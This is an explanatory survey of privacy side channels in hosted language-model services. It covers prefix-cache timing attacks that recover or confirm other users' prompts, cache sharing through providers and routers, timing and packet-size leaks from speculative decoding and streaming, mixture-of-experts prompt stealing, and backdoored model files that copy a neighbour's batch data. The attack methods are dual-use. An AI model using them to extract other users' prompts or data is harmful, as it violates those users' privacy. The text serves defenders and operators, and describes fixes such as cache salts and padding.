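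vLLM and similar engines calculate a hash for each 16-token block from its tokens and the hash of the block before it:

h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

H is the hash function. Because each hash depends on the previous one, changing a single token changes the hash of its block and of every later block. The server compares the new prompt's hashes with the stored ones in order and stops at the first mismatch.

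A match therefore always ends at a block boundary. In Addagada's example, two long prompts that first differ at token 1,990 share 124 blocks, while two that differ at token 5 share none. Prompts from different customers share many blocks if the application begins each one with pages of standard instructions, but almost none if it begins each one with the customer's account number.

SGLang stores prompts in a tree and can match them token by token, so an attacker can learn more from a partly correct guess. Neither engine separates cached prompts by customer unless the operator adds a customer-specific value, called a cache salt, to the cache key.

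### How many guesses does it take?

Suppose an attacker knows how a prompt begins and wants to learn the next *n* tokens, each of which has *k* plausible candidates. If the cache matches single tokens, the attacker tries up to *k* candidates for the first unknown token, keeps the one that produces a cache hit, and moves on to the next token. The search takes at most *kn* guesses.

If the cache matches only whole blocks of *B* tokens, the attacker has to guess all the tokens in a block together. When *B* is 16, a guess with 15 tokens right looks the same as one with none right. With *k* candidates for each token, the attacker may have to try up to *k*ᴮ combinations for each block.

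For eight unknown tokens with four candidates each, the maximum is:

| How the cache matches | Calculation | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 4 × 8 | 32 |
| Blocks of four tokens | 2 × 4⁴ | 512 |
| One block of eight tokens | 4⁸ | 65,536 |

Real vocabularies are much larger. Addagada calculates that a block of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 has about 10⁸³ possible contents, far too many to search.

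But the attacker often knows most of the block. Many applications insert the user's input into a fixed template, and other users of the same application may know its wording. If only *u* tokens in the block are unknown, the search takes at most *k*ᵘ guesses. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant whose template asks for a certain account's transactions. An eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, or between 10⁴ and 10⁶ if the attacker knows the branch prefix.

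Confirming a guess takes far fewer requests than recovering unknown text. To find out whether someone recently asked about a particular account, the attacker fills in its number and sends a single request. Larger blocks do not make this harder.

Commercial services usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, but standard instructions often exceed it. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined 17 publicly known openings used by the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. All were longer than 1,024 tokens, the higher of the two minimums they observed.

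### Recovering unknown prompts

PromptPeek, an attack on SGLang (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *I Know What You Asked*), uses the order of replies instead of their exact timing. It exploits SGLang's scheduling rule, which serves the waiting requests with the longest cached opening first.

In their example, the attacker already knows that a prompt begins "Imagine you are" and uses a local language model to generate candidates for the next word: "an", "a" and "the". The attacker sends these candidates among filler requests that all end in the same unlikely token. Once the first filler requests have run, the later ones match four cached tokens. The correct candidate also matches four, because the victim's prompt is cached, while the wrong ones match only three. SGLang therefore serves the correct candidate along with the filler and the wrong ones last.

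The attack recovered 95% of prompts in whole or in part without prior knowledge, on a local server running Llama2-13B on one A100. When the attacker knew the template, the rate for the user's input was 99%. For 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, many with odd symbols and typing errors, the attack without prior knowledge recovered 56 completely and 102 partly, and failed on 22.

The attacker needed fewer guesses when the text was more predictable. With some background knowledge, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without such knowledge and 24 with it. In another case, an attacker who knew a fitness template found the user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. These counts exclude filler requests. The attacker had to send more than 16 fillers before each group of candidates and more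 than 16 after it, because the server could run 16 requests at once.

PromptPeek recovered less of each prompt once the server had more than 200 simulated users, because their requests pushed the victim's cached text out of memory. Each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request per second. A commercial service is far busier, but it may also have much more room for cached text, especially if it moves old entries to disk.

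Song, Pang and colleagues timed the replies instead, which works under any scheduling rule (*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, 2024). They estimated that an A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.045 milliseconds to process one more prompt token, and 0.00035 milliseconds to load that token's keys and values from the cache. To detect such a small difference, they worked over a local network and repeated their measurements. With a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, a single measurement identified 88% of cache hits but also mistook 10% of misses for hits. Ten measurements identified 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses.

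The researchers then tried to recover 200 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They used a language model trained on similar prompts to guess each next token. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses on average but 111 requests, because each guess required timing both the candidate and a known miss repeatedly.

The reported recovery accuracy of 89% is a poor guide to how much of a prompt the attacker recovered. In the 100 most successful cases, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, often less than a sentence. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. The attack stopped whenever it failed to find the next token within 80 attempts, and Song and colleagues expect a better prediction model to recover more tokens.

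In another test, requiring the cache to match at least four tokens at once cut the recovery rate from 91.5% to 49.0% and roughly doubled the number of requests per token. vLLM's usual block of 16 tokens makes recovery without a template even harder.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a medical question-answering system that used a known template, with each patient's details placed after fixed instructions. One part of the attack software proposed likely inputs, and another used response times to estimate how much of each proposal had matched. The estimated length was right 87.13% of the time. The attack found the exact disease in 62% of cases, but the exact description of symptoms in only 13.5%. The guessing formula would predict this gap, since there are far fewer disease names than ways to describe symptoms.

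### Confirming a guess

An attacker with a good guess needs much less precise timing, because they only have to tell whether the whole text matches. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026) describes an April 2026 test on a rented RTX 3090 GPU running vLLM. A simulated victim kept sending the same 619-token system prompt. The simulated attacker tried five candidates once each, padded to nearly equal length because the response to a short prompt that misses the cache can start sooner than the response to a long one that hits it. The correct candidate took 76 milliseconds, and the four wrong ones took 133 to 136. On a laptop with a different engine, the correct candidate took 45 milliseconds and the wrong ones took 268 to 276.

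The results show that recent versions of vLLM leak prompts when the operator has not set a salt. They do not show that any commercial provider leaks prompts, because the tester ran both servers. The public register of software flaws lists this leak as CVE-2025-46570, with a low severity rating, and gives vLLM 0.9.0 as the fixed version. The fix is an optional salt, and the April test ran version 0.19.1 without one.

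Song and colleagues tried confirmation on DeepSeek's commercial API. They built an application that summarises PDF files and, like many small applications, sent all its users' requests through one developer account. The attacker had a list of 200 documents, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and wanted to know which ones another user had uploaded. The attacker counted any reply that began within two seconds as a hit, and so identified 89% of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Giving each DeepSeek customer a separate cache could not prevent this, because the application's users all shared one account.

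Knowing that someone uploaded a document can be valuable even to a person who already has a copy. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads reveal that it is working on a merger. But as with memory deduplication, a cache hit does not show who sent the text, unless the text identifies the sender or very few people share the cache.

The attacker also gets only one reliable test of each guess. Sending a guess puts it in the cache, so a second attempt will probably hit the cache whether or not the victim ever sent that text. To test the guess again, the attacker has to wait for the entry to expire or push it out with unrelated requests. Song and colleagues found that 15 requests of about 200 tokens were enough to push out an entry on their small test server. They did not try this on commercial services, to avoid disturbing other users.

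### Does the signal survive on a busy server?

Most of these experiments ran on lightly loaded machines. On a busy server, a cached prompt may wait behind other people's requests while an uncached one starts immediately. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this effect on a vLLM server that was also serving real users.

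The study measures the signal with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average times for misses and hits, divided by their typical spread. With only the real users' traffic, *d* was 0.78. When two programs began sending a steady stream of extra requests, it fell to 0.21. With four or eight programs, the average *d* was lower still, but the further drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

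In a separate experiment, Abu Bakar calculated how often a randomly chosen hit would be faster than a randomly chosen miss, with 50% expected by chance. The signal weakened but did not disappear when extra requests were added. The result was 65% with ordinary traffic, 53% when the extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, and 57% when they overlapped with nearly all of it.

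With two programs running, the cached request was faster in 63% of paired comparisons. An attacker who took a majority vote over nine independent comparisons would be right about 80% of the time. But the first attempt changes the cache, so the attacker would have to clear the cache and wait for the victim to send the prompt again before each new comparison.

The signal also weakened, from a *d* of 3.42 to 0.51, on a system that split the model across two GPUs. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive. The main server accepted at most 4,096 tokens per prompt, so the study does not cover long documents like those in the DeepSeek test, where a cache hit saves much more time. Load is therefore a serious obstacle to recovering text token by token, but it is less certain to stop someone from checking whether another customer submitted a particular long document.

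### Which providers shared caches between customers?

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used accounts they controlled and prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent.

The researchers measured cache misses by sending new random prompts. To attempt a hit, they sent a random prompt from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account. They collected 250 timings of each kind. If the provider did not share a cache between the accounts, both sets should follow the same distribution. They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the attempted hits were faster. They counted a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each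 test cost at most $8.44.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared cached text between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model and not the chat model GPT-4o mini. An embedding model turns text into numbers for search. They told the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

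Timing tests can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included a count of the tokens that came from its cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between cached and uncached prompts. Song and colleagues did find a difference at DeepSeek, perhaps because their documents were at least twice as long. Some of the nine providers where Gu and colleagues' audit detected no caching may therefore have cached prompts.

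Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts from these services. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. Even if each token were right 99% of the time, an attacker would get 100 in a row right only about 37% of the time.

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) repeated the audit at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between separate accounts that used these services directly. Several providers now document who can share a cache entry. Sun and colleagues checked OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation in August 2026.

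| Service | Who can share cached text, according to the provider | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation | Sun and colleagues |
| Anthropic's own API | Users in the same workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Users in the same organisation | Sun and colleagues |
| Groq and Fireworks | Users in the same organisation | Fahey |
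| DeepSeek | Only the same user (as of 2024) | Gu and colleagues |

Anthropic caches a prompt only when the customer requests it, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini have automatic caching. Sun and colleagues found no sharing between customers in any valid test of Gemini's automatic cache. At an unnamed provider, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached text. The researchers did not vary the identifier, so they could not establish that it caused the sharing.

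### How routers bring the leak back

A provider can keep customers separate only if it can tell them apart. Model routers such as OpenRouter usually forward requests through their own accounts, so the provider sees thousands of unrelated customers as one organisation.

Fahey sent prompts from two OpenRouter accounts to the same three providers, and this time all three providers shared cached text between the accounts. The evidence came from response times at Fireworks, and from a reply field that counts the input tokens supplied from cache at Groq and OpenAI. Every test prompt at Groq produced a cache hit between accounts, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when each customer used their own provider account through OpenRouter. Fahey contacted OpenRouter in November 2025. It acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

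The leak was still there the following summer, when Sun and colleagues found sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 widely used closed models they looked at on OpenRouter. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic in the sample. The researchers found no sharing for one model on the route they tested, got no clear result for 11, and did not test the other four.

Routers cannot easily give every customer a separate account. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates additional organisations only on request. Sun and colleagues also tested five open-source gateways, programs that companies use to run their own routers. None assigned customers to separate provider accounts by default.

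The token count is a better signal than response time because network delays and busy servers do not affect it. Sun and colleagues used it to recover unknown text through a commercial router. One of their accounts sent a known opening followed by eight secret words, each from a list of four. Another account recovered all eight in order. It had to evaluate 32 candidates, the number that the guessing formula gives, instead of up to 65,536 complete sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including the checks needed to rule out hits on the attacker's own guesses.

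The route Sun and colleagues chose reported the exact number of cached tokens. Other routes round the count to blocks of 128, which hides most single-token gains. The short word list also made the search unusually easy. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. Sun and colleagues found no commercial route on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text.

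## What do batching and speculative decoding reveal?

A model produces some passages faster than others because they take less computation. Anyone who can time the pieces of a streamed answer may therefore learn something about its content, even when caches are separate.

Some ways of speeding up a model save the same amount of work on every prompt, while others save work only where the text is easy to predict. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, note that "1 + 2 =" is easier to complete than "log(53.5) =". A server that does less work on the easier prompt also answers it sooner.

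### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding is the best-known method of this kind. It usually pairs the main model with a much smaller draft model, and they work in rounds:

1. The draft model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which is much faster than writing them one by one.
3. The server keeps the guesses up to the first one that the main model rejects, and adds the main model's own next token.
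4. The next round starts from there.

In speculative decoding, the main model checks the drafted tokens, so the answers do not get worse. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) reports a speedup of two to five times.

Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens per round, and each word or full stop is one token. A medical chatbot's answer might come out like this:

| Round | Draft model's guesses | Accepted | Text sent | Tokens sent |
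|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take two tablets daily | 1 | Take one | 2 |
| 2 | tablet twice a day | 4 | tablet twice a day with | 5 |
| 3 | water . Do not | 0 | food | 1 |
| 4 | . Do not exceed | 1 | . Avoid | 2 |
| 5 | alcohol . Call your | 0 | grapefruit | 1 |

If the service sends each round's tokens immediately, a network observer sees bursts of 2, 5, 1, 2 and 1 tokens. Encryption hides the words but not this pattern. Wei and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same question had similar patterns, while answers to different questions usually did not.

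### Timing GPT-4 and Claude

Carlini and Nasr first checked whether OpenAI's models answered easy prompts faster than harder ones by timing the first 100 tokens of each reply. The easy prompts included counting to 100, and the harder ones included writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview version from January 2024 was 10% faster on the easy prompts, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. The researchers did not try to identify which method OpenAI was using.

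They then trained a classifier on the time gaps between packets to tell apart two known prompts, one asking for the first 50 numbers and the other for 50 random numbers. It was right 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5, but at first only 60% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. The researchers could tell how many tokens each packet held from its size, and after they corrected for the grouping, the classifier made no mistakes.

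A real observer rarely knows that a user will send one of two specific prompts. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr tried to tell medical questions from programming questions using the sizes and timing of packets in a single reply. They were right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. In another test, they identified which of ten languages a story was written in, and were right about half the time.

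The classifiers can go out of date. The GPT-3.5 classifier's accuracy suddenly fell to chance about a month after training, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The Claude classifiers stayed accurate for the whole month.

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more, even without seeing the reply. In a local test, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question such as whether its first digit was 7. The researchers searched for a wording that the small draft model would misunderstand, and with the best one it always guessed "no". If the right answer was "yes", the main model rejected the guess and the second token came late. With a 7-billion-parameter main model, the attacker could infer the right answer from the timing 97.2% of the time.

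### Measuring packets instead of time

Wei and colleagues estimated the number of tokens in each round from packet sizes. In their attack on a medical chatbot, the attacker had a list of 50 questions that patients might ask. The attacker recorded the pattern of token counts for each question up to 30 times in advance and trained a classifier on the recordings.

Across four versions of speculative decoding, the classifier identified 77.6% to 100% of questions, compared with 2% by chance. These results are for a low temperature. Temperature is the setting that controls how much an answer varies between runs. At a higher temperature, accuracy for EAGLE, a version that vLLM supports, fell from 77.6% to 24%. Accuracy for REST, which takes its guesses from stored text, hardly changed.

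The EAGLE test ran on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user, and arrival times alone identified only 14.4% of the questions. Simulated heavy load reduced this to 6.4% but did not affect packet sizes. Carlini and Nasr's success rates were much higher, but choosing between two prompts is far easier than choosing among 50. Network delays clearly hide much of the timing signal.

The attack was also less accurate when patients worded their questions differently from the attacker's list. The classifier then identified the right question in at most 40% of cases with REST and about 20% with two other versions.

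REST can also leak its stored text. When several tokens arrive together, a user can infer that the guessed ones came from the store. Wei and colleagues asked a REST system for large amounts of text and collected 200,000 distinct sequences from its store in three hours. That store held a public collection of conversations, but a provider that stored its customers' chats could leak them to other customers in the same way. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend using only public data.

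Nobody appears to have repeated either attack on the commercial services of 2026, so the success rates above are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on today's ChatGPT or Claude, which may send their tokens quite differently. *Speedbumps* (2026), which studies ways to slow speculative decoding, cites both papers as evidence of the leak.

A provider can hide the pattern by sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated that an interval of 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. An interval of 10 milliseconds would cause almost no delay but add between 50% and 300% to traffic.

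Wei and colleagues instead padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes. The attack then did no better than guessing, but the text became 230 times larger. That figure excludes the formatting data around each token, which Carlini and Nasr put at about 150 bytes for Claude, so total traffic would grow much less. Sending the tokens of 20 rounds together adds no traffic, but the answer then appears in bursts, and the attack on REST was still 52% accurate.

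### Other clues from shared machines

A model with early exit stops partway through its layers once its confidence in an answer is high enough. In *GATEBLEED* (2025), an attacker could tell with 99.7% accuracy whether a small image classifier had stopped early, even though both paths took about the same time. The attacker did this by detecting whether part of an Intel processor had powered down, which required running code on that processor.

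Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often use more tokens on harder problems, according to *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026). A long wait may therefore indicate a difficult question. It is unclear how much an observer could learn from this, since nobody seems to have measured it as a leak.

Answer length can also leak to a customer who rents a different GPU in the same machine. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), the attacker times reads from the machine's main memory, which slow down while the victim's model is generating an answer. A short slowdown suggests a short answer, and so possibly a refusal. This way of inferring refusals does not work on models that answer forbidden questions at full length.

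Customers of the same model also share a queue. The server processes a limited number of tokens in each step, so when one prompt needs less work, every request behind it moves forward. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) used this to detect cached text. The attacker sends a guess between two groups of their own very short requests and counts how many steps those requests take to finish. On one idle GPU, a guess with 1,024 cached tokens brought each of the 16 requests behind it forward by 68 to 69 milliseconds.

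The method also works on a moderately busy server, because waiting in a queue does not change the number of steps. By contrast, Abu Bakar had found that extra load nearly erased the difference between cached and uncached replies. Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic at up to half of one server's capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single attempt had an advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) of at least 0.98.

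The attack fails if someone else's request arrives during the burst. For a 1,024-token text at half capacity, the attacker had to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. Even if the attacker could send the whole burst at once, the chance of an undisturbed reading would fall below 80% on a server that receives more than about ten other requests per second. Separate caches stop the attack, but delaying the cached reply does not, because the attacker is timing other requests.

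### Can a neighbour change the answer itself?

The size of a batch can change an answer slightly because it affects the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding, as in the disputed vLLM report. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. At most, a customer can learn from such a change how busy the server is.

A batch leaks information if one customer's results depend on what other customers in the same batch wrote. An operator can test for this by changing only the text of another customer's request, while keeping the batch size and the length of every request the same. If the first customer's results change consistently, information is crossing between the two.

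Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found such a leak in quantisation, which speeds up a model by rounding its numbers to a small set of levels. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the distance between them is

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

Dynamic quantisation calculates the step while the model runs. If it uses one step for the whole batch, a neighbour's request can change that step. Suppose one customer's values run from −1 to 1. The step is then 0.0078, and 0.5 is rounded to 0.502. If a neighbour's request contains a value of 9, the step grows to 0.039 and the same 0.5 is rounded to 0.510.

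The attacker sees the effect in the probability the service reports for each output token. To identify the neighbour's token, the attacker tries candidate tokens one at a time on a copy of the model until the probability matches.

Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6% to 100% of tokens this way, but only in batches of two and on tiny models with at most 135 million parameters. The figures also exclude runs that took more than four hours. When a model trained on children's stories was tested on news articles, only 8 of 100 runs finished within that limit.

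A commercial service would be much harder to attack. The test counted a match only if two values agreed to within about a millionth, but the probabilities varied visibly when the researchers sent the same prompt to a commercial host 20 times through OpenRouter. This variation hides the leak, so a host that removed it to make its answers repeatable would also remove that protection.

The simplest fix is to calculate a separate step for each token, which is also more accurate and can be faster. Most engines built for language models already do this with 8-bit integers. As of April 2026, vLLM still used one step for the whole batch by default in its online mode for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and SGLang offered this as an option.

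### Competing for experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts per layer and uses 6 for each token. This saves computation, but in some designs each expert can process only a limited number of tokens from a batch, so one token can take a place that another would have used.

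Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, attacked a design called expert-choice routing. Each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it from the whole batch, up to a capacity of

K = B × L × γ / N

where *B* is the number of requests, *L* their padded length in tokens, γ the average number of experts per token and *N* the number of experts. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, γ = 1 and 8 experts, each expert takes 160 tokens. A token that no expert picks skips that layer's experts.

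The attacker fills an expert's places until only one is left, then guesses the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the victim's token have the same score, and whichever comes first in the batch gets the place. The attacker submits the batch twice, reversing the order the second time. If the attacker's own output changes, the two tokens were tied and the guess was right.

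The attack fully recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, using an average of about 100 queries per token. Each message was a single common English word, which the attacker guessed letter by letter. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model, and replaced its normal router with expert-choice routing.

The attacker also needed a copy of the model, control over where requests were placed in the batch, and a way to have the victim's prompt repeatedly processed with their own. Working out which experts handled a token takes up to 2^(D×N) local calculations per guess, where *D* is the number of layers and *N* is the number of experts per layer. With 8 experts per layer, that is 65,536 calculations for two layers but about 10⁷⁷ for 32. Yona and colleagues call the attack currently infeasible against real systems.

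DeepSeek's models avoid this competition because the router chooses experts for each token separately. DeepSeek-V3 also adds a correction to each expert's score to spread the load, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this correction as being adjusted during training. If the host keeps the correction fixed afterwards, other customers' tokens cannot affect the choice of experts.

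Letting tokens choose their experts does not isolate users from each other if the experts can run out of room. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) caused an error in a victim's output by filling the places its tokens needed. The attack worked when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, but failed at 50% or more. Operators have a reason to set tight limits, because the whole batch waits for the busiest expert. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) reports that dropping 12% of the overloaded tokens made one version of Mixtral 85% faster.

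The choice of experts can also reveal text to someone on the same hardware. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out which experts DeepSeek-V2 Lite was using and reconstructed 92.8% of its responses. The attacker had to share a processor core with the victim or have access to the GPU's performance counters. An ordinary API customer has neither kind of access. Hosts that log expert choices should protect those logs as carefully as the text, according to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026).

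### Models altered to copy a neighbour's data

A host that runs a model file from a stranger faces a more direct risk. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to a model. These operations do nothing until a prompt begins with a secret trigger, and then the model copies data between requests in the batch.

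One version of the attack gives the attacker the victim's answer, and another replaces the victim's answer with one the attacker chose. Both always work once triggered, because they only move data in memory. A less predictable version tries to make the model repeat the victim's prompt in its output. With the best placement, this succeeded on 93% to 100% of test prompts, depending on the model.

The attacker has to alter the model file before the host loads it, for instance by uploading a converted copy of a popular model to a public site. The attacker cannot easily target a particular person, because the server decides who shares a batch.

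Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that examines a model before anyone uses it. It numbers each request in a batch and tracks the numbers through every operation. For each value, it records only the lowest and highest numbers of the requests that could have influenced it. If the two numbers differ, data from different requests has mixed.

The researchers ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It proved 361 safe for the input sizes tested and found mixing in 269. In all 269, the cause was dynamic quantisation that used one step size for the whole batch, not a planted backdoor. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050. It does not yet support every operation, or models whose array sizes depend on the data.

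Checking a file takes less than half an hour and is needed only once per version. But the checker covers only the model's own calculations and relies on the surrounding software to keep the KV caches apart, so it would not have found the GLM-5.3 bug, which was in SGLang.

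## What can a network observer learn from encrypted AI responses?

A streamed answer can produce hundreds of encrypted packets, and a network observer can see the size and timing of each one. Researchers have used this information to infer topics, languages and sometimes whole sentences.

An internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi can record this traffic without the user or the AI service noticing. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), which introduced one of these attacks, also warns of governments that monitor traffic at an internet provider.

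### How a packet gives away the length of a token

TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, generally uses ciphers that preserve length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

If a service sends each token in its own message, the size of the message reveals the length of the token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows this with an answer about Portugal. The first packet was 95 bytes and carried "Port", and the second was 93 bytes and carried "ug", so each had 91 bytes of overhead. An observer can learn this overhead by using the service themselves, then subtract it from the size of every packet.

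Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, were the first to turn this leak into an attack. One of their examples is the sentence "I need more details about your rash." A token usually includes the space before the word, so "need" counts as five characters. With Cloudflare's 91 bytes of overhead, an observer would see these packets:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
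|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet size in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| Token length | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Some services, including ChatGPT at the time, sent the whole answer so far with each new token. For these services, the observer subtracts each message's size from the size of the next.

### From lengths to sentences

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths. If an observer knew that a sentence read "She has a ... and a ..." and that the missing nouns had four and five letters, nearly 800,000 combinations would fit. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into English.

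Their software first splits the answer into sentence-like segments at tokens of length 1, which are almost always punctuation. One model reconstructs the first segment, and a second model reconstructs each later segment using the previous one as context. The researchers trained both models on answers from GPT-4, because chatbots often reuse the same phrases, especially at the start of an answer. When they trained on ordinary web text instead, the success rate fell to about 5%.

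In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the attack revealed the topic of 53% of first segments and reconstructed 27% very accurately. For whole answers, the success rate was 38%. On topics unlike those in the training data, it was 28%. In traffic captured from real services, some of which grouped tokens, the attack succeeded on 36% to 38% of first segments from the ChatGPT website and 30% to 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, but only 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

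A reconstruction counted as successful can still contain serious errors. In one, a sentence about alcohol and liver function became one about alcohol and sleep patterns. The observer also cannot check a reconstruction against the real answer. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models.

### The length of the whole answer

A service can hide token lengths by sending the complete answer at once, but an observer still sees the answer's total size and how long it took. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that these can be enough to identify the language of a translation or the result of a classification.

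A model takes about the same time to produce each token, so the total time gives a good estimate of the number of tokens. Languages differ in how many bytes of text each token covers, and in how long a translation is compared with the original. The attacker measures both values for 1,000 translations into each language, then compares them with measurements from up to 50 of the victim's requests. The attack identified the language of the translations with an average precision of 76% to 83% using only response times from models on Amazon's servers. With exact token counts, precision was close to 100% for languages such as Chinese, Russian and Arabic. Carlini and Nasr also found that German, Russian and Chinese were particularly easy to recognise in traffic from the ChatGPT website.

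A network observer can infer how a model classified something when the model explains its decision, because some results tend to get longer explanations than others. Over the internet, one attack inferred GPT-4o's result 74.7% of the time. The attacker has to know what task the application performs, so this mainly threatens single-purpose tools, such as one that sorts medical notes.

### Looking for one topic

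A state may only want to know who is asking about a banned subject, and it can learn this without reconstructing any text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this kind of surveillance on 28 models, using questions about the legality of money laundering as the target.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and sent each one 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the packet sizes and times of the answers and trained classifiers to detect the target topic from this data. They then tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training.

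A detector's recall is the share of target conversations it catches, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The score also varied by host. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 98.0% when OpenAI served the model and 89.7% when Microsoft did.

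### When does an alert mean anything?

Nearly half the recorded conversations were about money laundering, but such conversations are rare in ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision for one target conversation among 10,000 others. At that ratio,

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is the share of unrelated conversations that the detector wrongly flags.

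Suppose an internet provider monitors 100 conversations about money laundering and a million about other things. Its detector catches 20 of the 100, a recall of 20%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.0002% | 2 | 20 | 91% |

If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unrelated conversations, 98% of its alerts would be false. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than one in 50,000.

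McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 models at 20% recall, and for eight of those at 50% recall as well. These projections rest on a small test. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce the 10.5% figure, so "100%" probably means that the detector raised no false alarms in a test of about that size.

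A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.13% would still have about a 5% chance of passing such a test without a mistake. If it caught 20% of the target conversations, 1.5% of its alarms would be correct. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 50,000, the researchers would need about 150,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm. Microsoft acknowledges that the amount and variety of its data limit these projections, but it also describes the results as meaning no false alarms.

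Alerts are more useful when the topic is more common. With a recall of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about two thirds of alerts would be correct if there were one target conversation for every 100 others.

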